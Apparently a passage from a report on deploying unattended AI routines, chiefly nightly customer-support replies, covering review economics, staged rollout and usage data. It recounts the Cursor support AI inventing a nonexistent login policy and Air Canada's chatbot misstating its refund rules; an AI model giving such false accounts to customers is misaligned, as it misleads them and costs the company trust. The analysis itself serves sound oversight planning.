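The last step depends heavily on timing. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao, where an AI replied to customers in live chats and a worker supervised. When monitoring software called in the worker because the customer had become frustrated, customers rated the chats 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale than comparable chats handled entirely by people, and the share who came back with the same problem was 6 percentage points higher. When the software called in the worker because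 the request was beyond the AI's abilities, neither measure differed significantly.

Some of that gap may exist because the frustrated customers started with worse problems, which matching similar chats can't fully rule out. The workers also made less effort after taking over these chats from the AI, replying more slowly and sending fewer messages. A ticket routine should probably hand a ticket to a person, instead of drafting another reply, when the customer first sounds upset or writes a second time about the same problem.

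### Who sends the reply?

The shop could use the same model in three ways. Staff could ask it for help with each reply, the routine could draft replies overnight for staff to send in the morning, or the routine could send replies itself. Different errors reach customers in each case.

| Error | Staff ask the AI for help | The routine drafts, staff send | The routine sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The routine overlooks a ticket | Doesn't arise, because staff work through the queue | Gets through if staff see only the drafts | Gets through unless a script counts the tickets |
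| The reply invents a policy | Staff who know the rules usually catch it | A careful reviewer catches it, but a hurried one may not | Gets through unless a script checks the quotation |
| The reply gets a detail of the order wrong | Staff probably catch it, because they have the order open | Often gets through, because the reviewer hasn't looked up the order | Gets through unless a program checks the records |
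| The reply answers the wrong question | Staff usually catch it, having read the ticket first | Gets through if the reviewer reads only the draft | Gets through |
| An employee mistypes an amount | Gets through | Can happen when she edits a draft | Doesn't arise |

The middle version may be less safe than the first, though they look almost equally safe, because the reviewer starts from a finished answer and may never form her own view of the problem. Showing her the ticket and the order beside the draft would help.

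There is good evidence for the first version from live chat. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report an experiment in which Alibaba randomly gave some of its after-sales staff an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a proposed solution at the start of a chat. Staff could use, change or ignore the draft. Service became faster and ratings rose, but the number of customers who returned with the same problem within three days did not change significantly.

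Staff with the lowest previous ratings gained most. The top fifth got lower ratings than before, and more of their customers contacted support again. Ni and colleagues suspect that the AI disrupted how experienced workers switch between several chats, since those workers spent longer away from each one. They doubt that the top workers trusted the AI too much, because those workers used it less than others did. A support desk may do better to let its best people work without the AI's drafts.

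Alibaba's other experiment comes closer to the third version because the AI sent its own replies, though a supervisor was assigned to each chat. The experiment covered standard requests, 5.8% of all chats. Wang and colleagues found that these chats became 16.8% shorter and their ratings fell by 0.41 points. Repeat contacts within seven days did not change significantly. Ratings for the other chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because staff could give them more attention.

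Even in the chats that the AI finished alone, ratings were 0.86 points lower than in comparable human chats, although customers were no more likely to come back. The researchers attributed the lower ratings to the AI's manner rather than its solutions. The experiment ran in August 2024, so a current model may well leave a better impression.

### When does review pay for itself?

All the figures in this example are invented. The shop answers 200 tickets a night, and 3% of the drafts, or six, are wrong. A reviewer paid $30 an hour spends two minutes on each ticket, so review costs $1 a ticket, or $200 a night. She catches 70% of the wrong drafts, an average of 4.2 a night. Stopping an error therefore costs about $48, so review saves money when a wrong reply would cost the shop more than that.

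In general, let *e* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *d* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *r* the cost of reviewing one ticket. Review pays when the average loss from a wrong reply is greater than *r*/(*ed*). The number of tickets makes no difference. At $1 a ticket, the break-even losses are:

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Reviewer catches 50% | Reviewer catches 70% | Reviewer catches 90% |
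|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200 | $143 | $111 |
| 3% | $67 | $48 | $37 |
| 10% | $20 | $14 | $11 |

As a routine makes fewer errors, reading every draft becomes harder to justify. The reviewer may also catch a smaller share of the errors as she comes to trust the routine. If she caught only 13.6% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused dangerous commands, and 3% of drafts contained errors, each error would have to cost about $245 for reading every draft to break even.

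The answer also depends on which errors are counted. T-Tech's assessors found at least one error in 9.3% of the AI conversations they reviewed in its main trial, but a separate review found critical errors in only 0.7%. With a 70% catch rate, the break-even loss per error is about $15 at the higher rate and about $204 at the lower one. A company that uses the higher rate has to use the average cost of all those errors, most of which are minor, not the cost of a disaster.

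Suppose a wrong reply about a refund costs the shop $150 on average, because the shop pays money it didn't owe or has to honour a promise. A wrong reply about a password reset costs $5, because the customer asks again. At the original error and catch rates, $1 of review prevents $3.15 of losses on a refund ticket and about 10 cents on a password ticket. The shop should hold refund replies for review and send password replies without it.

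The $5 figure assumes that the routine only sends a link to the normal reset page, which verifies the customer's identity. If the agent could change the account's email address, one wrong reply might give a thief control of the account. The rule for holding a reply should therefore depend on what the reply does, not on the ticket's subject. For example, telling a customer how to apply for a refund is much closer in risk to sending a reset link than to issuing the refund.

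The calculation uses average losses and treats the errors as separate, but a nightly run can repeat one error many times. If the agent misreads the returns policy, it might give 40 customers the same wrong deadline. Reading a sample works well against this kind of fault. If a fault affects 20% of the drafts and the reviewer has a 70% chance of recognising it in each affected draft, reading 20 drafts costs $20 and gives her about a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The same sample catches only about a tenth as many scattered errors as a full review would.

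### Wrong answers at Air Canada and Cursor

The best-known ruling on an automated support answer is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights and applied, but Air Canada refused because its policy ruled out claims after travel.

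Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

This was a live chat, although nobody at the airline was watching it. The answer included a link to the correct policy, but the Civil Resolution Tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, and the airline never explained what kind of chatbot it used, so the case isn't evidence about language models in particular. Still, the reasoning would apply just as easily to an email that a company's routine sends overnight, so a link to the correct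 policy at the bottom wouldn't excuse a mistake above it.

In April 2025, an AI answering support emails unattended for the code editor Cursor told users about a login policy that did not exist. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that users were being logged out when they switched devices. When they asked support, the AI, signing as "Sam", replied that this was expected under a new policy. According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature. The story spread among developers, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, apologised and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

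Of the two cases, this one is closer to the ticket routine, though the customer's email, not a timer, probably triggered the reply. Requiring the agent to quote an existing policy would probably have stopped the reply, because there was no such policy to quote. One reply can lose a company far more than the value of one customer. Goldman doesn't say how many customers cancelled, but the damage clearly extended beyond the people who had written to support.

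### Results from large deployments

T-Tech's results are self-reported, but they come from a randomised trial. For eight days, the company compared its new agent with its older scripted bot, with about 17,500 conversations for each. The new agent closed 80.8% of conversations without staff, compared with 63.3% for the older bot. Repeat contacts within 48 hours were also lower, at 28.9% compared with 34.1%, so the higher closure rate didn't just reflect conversations that customers then had to reopen. The critical-error rate was 0.7%, well below the company's limit of 5%. The trial covered questions about one referral programme, and it compared the agent with a weaker bot, not with people.

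Nubank has also published its own results from tests of five agents. Customer satisfaction, measured by asking whether customers would recommend the service, rose by 4.5 to 40 points compared with earlier systems. It remained below the score for expert staff in every case, by 1.1 points for managing cards and 23.6 for managing debt. The share of customers served without staff rose by 29 percentage points for card delivery, but by less than 8 points in three other areas, and it fell slightly in the fifth. The earlier card-delivery agent was easy to improve on because it could only search articles and transfer customers to a person, while the new one could also order a replacement card.

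Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can usually raise satisfaction by automating less. If the AI passes every frustrated customer to staff, the AI's scores improve and the staff's may get worse. An AI agent's satisfaction score therefore means little without the share of customers the agent served.

Klarna, the Swedish payments company, claimed that a chatbot was handling two-thirds of its service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time employees (Fortune, 2024). By May 2025, it was recruiting people for customer service after its approach had led to "lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025). In PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski blamed too much emphasis on cost.

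This was only a partial retreat from AI, though news reports often call it simply a retreat. Later in 2025, Siemiatkowski said the AI was doing the work of 853 employees and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive. Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports that he expects the whole company to shrink from about 3,000 people to under 2,000. All of these figures come from Klarna. The customer-service figures cover live chat, and none of them measures how many customers got a correct answer.

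According to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*, the Ikea store operator Ingka introduced a chatbot that can handle about 47% of enquiries and retrained many of its support staff as interior design advisers.

### What "resolved" can mean

Companies often count a conversation as resolved if it closed without help from a member of staff. Stoianov and colleagues call this measure "automation" rather than "resolution", because a customer may leave without a solution.

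In a hypothetical example, one bot solves 70 of 100 problems and passes the other 30 to staff. A second bot solves 60, passes on 15, and answers the remaining 25 so unhelpfully that the customers give up. The usual count treats every problem not passed to staff as resolved, so the second bot has a resolution rate of 85% and the first has 70%. Many support desks also close a ticket automatically after several days without a reply, whether the customer is satisfied or has given up.

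Repeat contacts reveal some of these failures. At Alibaba, 43% of all chats led to another contact about the same problem within seven days. People handled most of those chats, so the shop should compare its routine's repeat-contact rate with its own staff's rate on similar tickets, not with zero. The measure misses customers who cancel their accounts or dispute the charge with their bank instead of writing again.

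Few customers give ratings, which limits their value as a measure. Only 17% of the chats in Wang and colleagues' experiment received one. At Alibaba, ratings rose when staff had the assistant and fell for the standard requests that the AI answered itself, but repeat contacts didn't change significantly in either case. A good rating therefore can't be taken as proof that the customer's problem was solved.

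For some tickets, the shop can look up whether the parcel arrived, the refund reached the customer or the customer logged in after the reset. For the rest, staff could ask a small random sample of customers who never answered whether the reply had helped.

These checks matter more for a nightly routine than for a chatbot. A customer who gets a useless answer in a live chat can object within seconds, but one who gets it by email at 2 a.m. and replies in the morning may wait until the following night for another attempt. More customers will probably give up when they have to wait that long, so the results from T-Tech, Nubank and Alibaba, which all come from back-and-forth conversations, may overstate how well scheduled replies would work.

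### Releasing the routine in stages

Nubank first gives a new version of an agent 1% to 5% of conversations and watches satisfaction, errors and transfers to staff. That works for a bank with over 100 million customers, but 1% of the shop's tickets would be only two a night. The shop can instead limit the risk by starting with one narrow class of ticket. The limits in this plan are invented.

| Stage | What the routine does | When to move on | When to go back |
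|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drafts replies to all tickets and sends none | 300 checked drafts about parcel tracking contain no serious errors and at most 6 wrong replies (2%) | If over 10% of drafts are wrong, staff stop using them until someone repairs the prompt |
| 2 | Sends replies about parcel tracking and holds the rest | The routine stays within its limit for four weeks | If 4 of the week's 100 checked replies are wrong (4%), or one contains a serious error, return to stage 1 |
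| 3 | Also sends password-reset links and return instructions, adding one class at a time | Each new class first passes the test in stage 1 | If a class exceeds the limits from stage 2, the routine goes back to drafting that class only |

Serious errors might include revealing another customer's address or promising money. If 300 drafts contain no serious errors, the true rate is probably below about 1%, by the rule of three. If a quarter of the shop's tickets are about parcel tracking, the shop can collect 300 drafts on that topic in six nights.

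The limit of four in 100 is a compromise between false alarms and slow detection. If the true error rate is 1% and the errors are independent, a week's sample will contain four or more errors in only about 2% of weeks. If the rate has risen to 5%, the sample will reach the limit in about 74% of weeks, so the shop would usually notice within a week or two.

The cost calculation helps set the limit for each class. Review saves money once the error rate exceeds *r*/(*dL*), where *L* is the average loss from a wrong reply. If a wrong answer about a parcel costs $25, that rate is 5.7%, so a limit of 4% leaves some margin. If a wrong refund reply costs $150, the rate is just under 1%, so a 4% limit would be far too loose. The shop should keep holding refund replies until it has much stronger evidence.

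Replaying old tickets can weed out bad versions before stage 1, but researchers disagree about how much more it can predict. At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues found that versions with fewer failures in offline tests also earned higher customer satisfaction. In tests by Stoianov and colleagues at T-Tech, one version matched good staff answers more closely than another and won 74% of the direct comparisons that had a winner. With real customers, it closed 78.6% of conversations without staff, while the other closed 84.4%. The studies may differ because Nubank tested for specific failures, such as not checking delivery data, while T-Tech rewarded resemblance to a model answer.

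A routine should go back to stage 1 when its model changes. When Nubank moved an agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up customer data before answering unless the prompt explicitly required it. Adding one instruction fixed this, and the new version then did better than the old one. If a company had kept sending replies during such a change, its customers would have found the problem before its staff did.

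Going back a stage also requires people to take over the work. Reviewing 200 drafts at two minutes each takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. If the shop has let its support staff go by the time the routine reaches stage 3, it can still stop the routine from replying, but customers will wait while it hires someone to write the replies.

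## Measuring how far work has shifted and what it yields

The shop can judge its routine by checking a sample of replies and counting the customers who write again. It is much harder to tell how far work in general has moved from interactive sessions to unattended runs, partly because the published figures measure different things. Some measure how much AI use is automated, others measure how much the AI decides for itself, and a few are meant to show whether more useful work results.

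A high figure on one of these measures doesn't imply a high figure on the others. A routine that sorts bug reports into five fixed categories is fully automated, but the agent decides very little. An agent that designs a whole website while an engineer watches decides a great deal, but the session is still interactive. Neither job yields much if nobody reads the labels or visits the website.

### How much use is automated?

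The longest series of figures comes from the Economic Index, Anthropic's recurring study of how people use Claude. A model sorts a sample of conversations into five types, which *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) divides into two groups. In *automation*, the user hands over a task and Claude either completes it with little back-and-forth ("directive" conversations) or gets feedback from the user as needed ("feedback loops"). In *augmentation*, the user asks for an explanation, works through a task with Claude, or asks Claude to check the user's own work.

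The automation share is the percentage of conversations in the first group. Anthropic tracks it for Claude.ai, its chat service, and for its API.

| Date of the data | Claude.ai, automated | Claude.ai, augmented | API, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | No figure yet |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 75% |

On Claude.ai, automation briefly overtook augmentation and then fell back. *Economic primitives*, the January 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026), suggests that new features such as file creation and persistent memory may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. Anthropic still sees a long-term trend towards automation, because automation's share was four points higher in November than in January.

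A four-point change is small for this method. When Appel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify the August conversations, 49% counted as automated, compared with 45% when they used the older Sonnet 3.7. The choice of model therefore made as much difference as ten months of changing use. They found that directive use rose with either model, so the increase up to August was probably real, though its size is uncertain.

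The figures for February 2026 are less complete. Augmentation on Claude.ai rose slightly to 53%, according to PPC Land, a trade publication. *Learning curves*, the March edition (Anthropic, 2026), reports that automation in the API data "decreased sharply", but its main text gives no number. The main text of the June edition gives no new overall split.

PPC Land attributes the fall in API automation to a change in how workflows are classified. Another possible cause is that Claude Code had grown to a large share of the API sample. Its users often steer the agent as it works, so adding their sessions could lower the automation share even if companies ran as many unattended jobs as before.

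In the February data, people who had used Claude for at least six months were more likely than newer users to work through a task with it and less likely to hand over the whole task. Yet Anthropic's earlier study of autonomy found that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually. Both can be true, because someone can let an agent act without asking and still redirect it often.

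### Why API use is not scheduled use

An API call shows only that a program sent the request, and a person may be using that program, so the 77% doesn't measure how much business use runs unattended. When a customer types a question into a shop's support bot, the bot may call Claude through the API while she waits. An engineer's live session in Claude Code can also appear in the API data as many small calls that the classifier labels as separate tasks.

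Anthropic's definition of automation includes some sessions that this report calls interactive. It counts feedback loops as automation, and one of its examples is "edit this email…make it more casual", where the user read the first version and asked for a change. Directive conversations are also hard to classify, because the transcript looks much the same whether the session ran unattended or the user watched every step without needing to object.

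The API figures may also miss some scheduled work, because an office worker can schedule a weekly summary in Anthropic's own apps without writing a program that calls the API. The automation share could therefore overestimate or underestimate unattended work, and the Index doesn't show by how much.

### What starts a run?

A direct measure of the shift would be the share of runs that start on a schedule or an event. None of the large vendors appears to have published that figure, but two research teams have published something close.

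*Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses two weeks of records from a large platform for general-purpose agents, which handles coding, data analysis, office work and automated operations. Several of the researchers work at Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company. Of the 1.42 million tasks, 35.8% began by automated activation, and users started the rest. The researchers don't separate tasks triggered by a schedule from those triggered by an event. "Automated" also describes only how a task began, so a person may have been watching some of these tasks.

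The automated tasks were lighter than the ones users started. Their median active time was 7.6 seconds, compared with 21.1 seconds, and they sent the model about half as much text per request. Of the recurring work, 88.3% was in groups that typically ran again within half an hour. A single check that runs every five minutes adds 288 tasks a day. The automated share of tasks therefore probably overstates how much of the platform's work is automated.

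GitHub's records show something very different. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 sessions from GitHub's cloud agent platform in 40,565 popular public repositories between May 2025 and September 2026. Copilot ran nearly all the sessions, and almost every one has a recorded trigger.

| What started the session | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| A comment, review or other request on a pull request | 49.5% |
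| A prompt typed on the website, in an app or in a coding tool | 19.2% |
| An assigned issue | 18.0% |
| The GitHub API, Copilot chat, or a link to another service such as Slack or Sentry | 10.8% |
| A failed automated workflow | 1.9% |
| A security, quality or coverage alert | 0.3% |
| Rare triggers, including schedules | 0.1% |

Failed workflows and alerts account for 2.2% of sessions. Even if all sessions in the mixed group (10.8%) and all those with rare triggers were automatic too, the total would be only about 13%. Schedules account for at most 0.1% of sessions.

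The two studies show that the share of scheduled work depends heavily on the platform, so neither 36% nor 2% can represent AI work as a whole. Scheduled coding may be more common outside the data that Richards and colleagues studied. They couldn't include private repositories, where a company is more likely to keep its nightly jobs, or agents that run on developers' own machines. Their data also begin well before most vendors offered schedules for their coding agents.

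### How much does the AI decide?

The June 2026 Economic Index rates how much each conversation leaves to Claude's judgement, on a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Translations and calculations score low because the request largely determines the answer. Apps, games and presentations score high because Claude has to choose among many possible designs.

Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork. About a third of the gap arises because people use Claude Code to produce different things, and the rest, about 0.25 points, because they delegate more of the work on the same kinds of task. For blog posts and articles, a typical chat or Cowork conversation involved 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session had one prompt from a person.

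Better models could explain the gap, since Opus, Anthropic's more capable class of model, was used in 54% of the Claude Code sessions but only 10% of the other conversations. When Anthropic compared only conversations that used Sonnet, the gap shrank to 0.26 points. The product itself therefore seems to matter, although people who choose Claude Code for a blog post may be more willing to delegate.

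The measure is also only as accurate as the model that applies it, and 0.37 points is a modest gap on a five-point scale. The count of prompts is easier to interpret, but it doesn't show whether anyone was present. A session in which a person types one prompt and watches for ten minutes has the same count as a routine that runs unattended.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures how users and Claude divided decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. For each session, a model listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

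A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around ten actions per prompt. It took about 16 actions per prompt when it made most of the planning decisions and about eight when the user kept control of execution.

The study doesn't measure unattended work. Anthropic excluded sessions that ran in print mode, through its software development kit, or in another company's code editor, partly because much of this use comes from automated tools rather than a conversation with a person. It calls the omitted non-interactive use "a substantial share of activity" but gives no figure, and says finding a way to measure it is a priority. The stated exclusions depend on how Claude Code ran, not on what started it, so the sample could still include a few scheduled runs from the desktop app or the cloud.

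Still, one result is useful to anyone who writes a routine. Sessions by novices reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or better. The classifier rated each user's expertise at the task by how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Verified success required both a judgement that the user had achieved their goal and hard evidence, such as passing tests or a matching commit.

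A saved prompt can include an expert's directions and checks, but not the corrections she would make during a run, which may matter most when something goes wrong. Among sessions that hit trouble, experts reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Anthropic compared similar kinds of work, but the gap may still partly reflect other differences between experts and novices.

### Research at Anthropic and OpenAI

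AI companies also measure their own work, and they make much bolder claims about it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index. The company says Claude "led" less than 1% of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August.

"Led" still means under human supervision, so the 26% isn't a share of unattended work. Anthropic discloses that its own models made the ratings. A model might overrate a similar model's contribution, or give too little credit to ideas that researchers never typed. Such a bias would distort the level more than the trend if it stayed the same from February to August. An outside team could test for bias by rating a sample of the same projects without seeing the model's scores.

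OpenAI's figures better show what happens when people are available to help. In September 2026 the company announced that it had an "automated research intern", which under human direction can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

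That figure covers only the tasks that succeeded. If agents completed a hypothetical 80% of such tasks with people available to help, and more than half of those successes needed help, they would complete fewer than 40% unaided. METR's time horizons measure success without help, so they are not directly comparable to OpenAI's success count, which includes tasks completed with help. The unaided rate is the relevant one for a company that wants to run a job overnight.

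### Does more useful work result?

More automation and autonomy are worth having only if the results are useful. Researchers can partly test this in software, where they can follow the work from code to release to use.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. At the upper figure, developers did more than twice as much coding per release. MIT Sloan describes the results in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

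Some of the extra code may have been wasted or waiting for review. A review backlog is plausible because a study of one company by He and colleagues found that pull requests grew much faster than the number of reviewers. But each release can also contain more than it used to, so the same number of releases may bring more improvements.

Downloads are a closer measure of what users want, but they miss a good deal. A fix that prevents a crash may attract no new users, and a tool that a company builds for its own staff may have no public downloads. People also have limited time for new software, so one program may gain downloads that another loses. The result is still a good reason not to treat lines of code or pull requests as a measure of value. However, it doesn't separate attended from unattended work, so it can't show whether routines do better or worse than live sessions.

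Users report large gains. In Anthropic's spring 2026 survey, 86% of respondents said that AI made them faster and 69% said that it improved the quality of their work. The sample was about 9,700 Claude users with enough recorded use to include. Anthropic excluded infrequent users, so people who had found the product useless were unlikely to take part. A worker may also be right that she writes reports faster, even if her company gains nothing because nobody needed more reports.

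Evidence about company profits is weaker still. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect of AI on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%.

The survey doesn't establish that agents have spread without making companies more money. The first figure covers only large firms, and a firm can be scaling up agents that people watch closely. The second counts firms that report any effect, so it would stay flat even if the firms already in that group doubled their gains. Earnings can also lag behind a change in how people work. Both figures are self-reported, and few firms can isolate what AI contributed to a year's profit. The flat share is evidence against a rapid, widespread effect on profits, but not against useful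 results from particular routines.

### How to compare attended and unattended work

None of these studies compares the same tasks with and without a person present. Comparing existing records wouldn't be enough, because people choose which work to automate. On the platform Zheng and colleagues studied, the automated tasks were much lighter, so if they succeeded more often, that might only be because they were easier.

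Researchers could take an easy first step with existing records. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) divides the life of a Copilot pull request into an initial phase, in which the agent works alone, and any later rounds in which people and the agent work together. Reviewers could compare the code at the end of the initial phase with the final version to see what people's later guidance added. The comparison wouldn't show what a person could have prevented by watching the agent work, and it would cover only the pull requests that people chose to give another round.

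A proper experiment would start with several hundred real tasks from a team's backlog. Since an agent can attempt the same task repeatedly from identical copies of the repository, the researchers could run every task in three ways, with the same model, tools and permissions:

1. An engineer writes a prompt as she normally would, watches the agent, and corrects it as needed.
2. The agent gets the same opening prompt, but nobody watches.
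3. The agent gets a fuller prompt, which an engineer has improved after a trial run on a similar task, and nobody watches.

The difference between the first two would show what the engineer's presence contributes. The third matters because a fair test of routines should use the kind of prompt a routine needs. If the third did as well as the first, the engineer could put most of their contribution into the prompt beforehand. Each version of a task would need a different engineer, so that nobody had learned the answer from an earlier attempt.

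Reviewers would then judge the results without knowing which method produced them. They would need to check the results again after a month, because some faults appear only in use. The researchers should record all the time people spent, including writing the prompt, watching, reviewing and repairing.

Counting human time can change which method looks better. In a hypothetical example, attended tasks take 20 minutes of human time each and 80% of the results are useful, while unattended tasks take 15 minutes, mostly for review, and 60% are useful. Both methods yield 2.4 useful results per hour of human time. A study that reported only the success rate or only the time per task would wrongly make one method look more productive. The better choice would depend on how much harm the wrong results did before anyone caught them.

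Researchers need more tasks to detect a smaller difference. For two separate groups with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs roughly 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² tasks to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 70% one takes about 290 tasks in each group, or probably somewhat fewer if researchers run every task under both conditions.

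Single tasks can't show how a routine fails over time, so a second part of the study would run some of the jobs every night for two or three months. The researchers could secretly introduce a harmless fault, such as a renamed column in a spreadsheet, and count how many bad results accumulate before someone notices. The attended group should run for as long, so any approval fatigue has time to set in.

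Rare but serious errors would remain hard to compare. If 1% of attended runs and 2% of unattended ones caused serious harm, the same formula shows that the study would need about 2,300 tasks in each group, more than most teams could have experts review. The researchers could hold all messages and changes to live systems in a test environment and have a program flag the dangerous ones, so that people would review only those. They would still miss any kind of harm that the program's developers hadn't anticipated.
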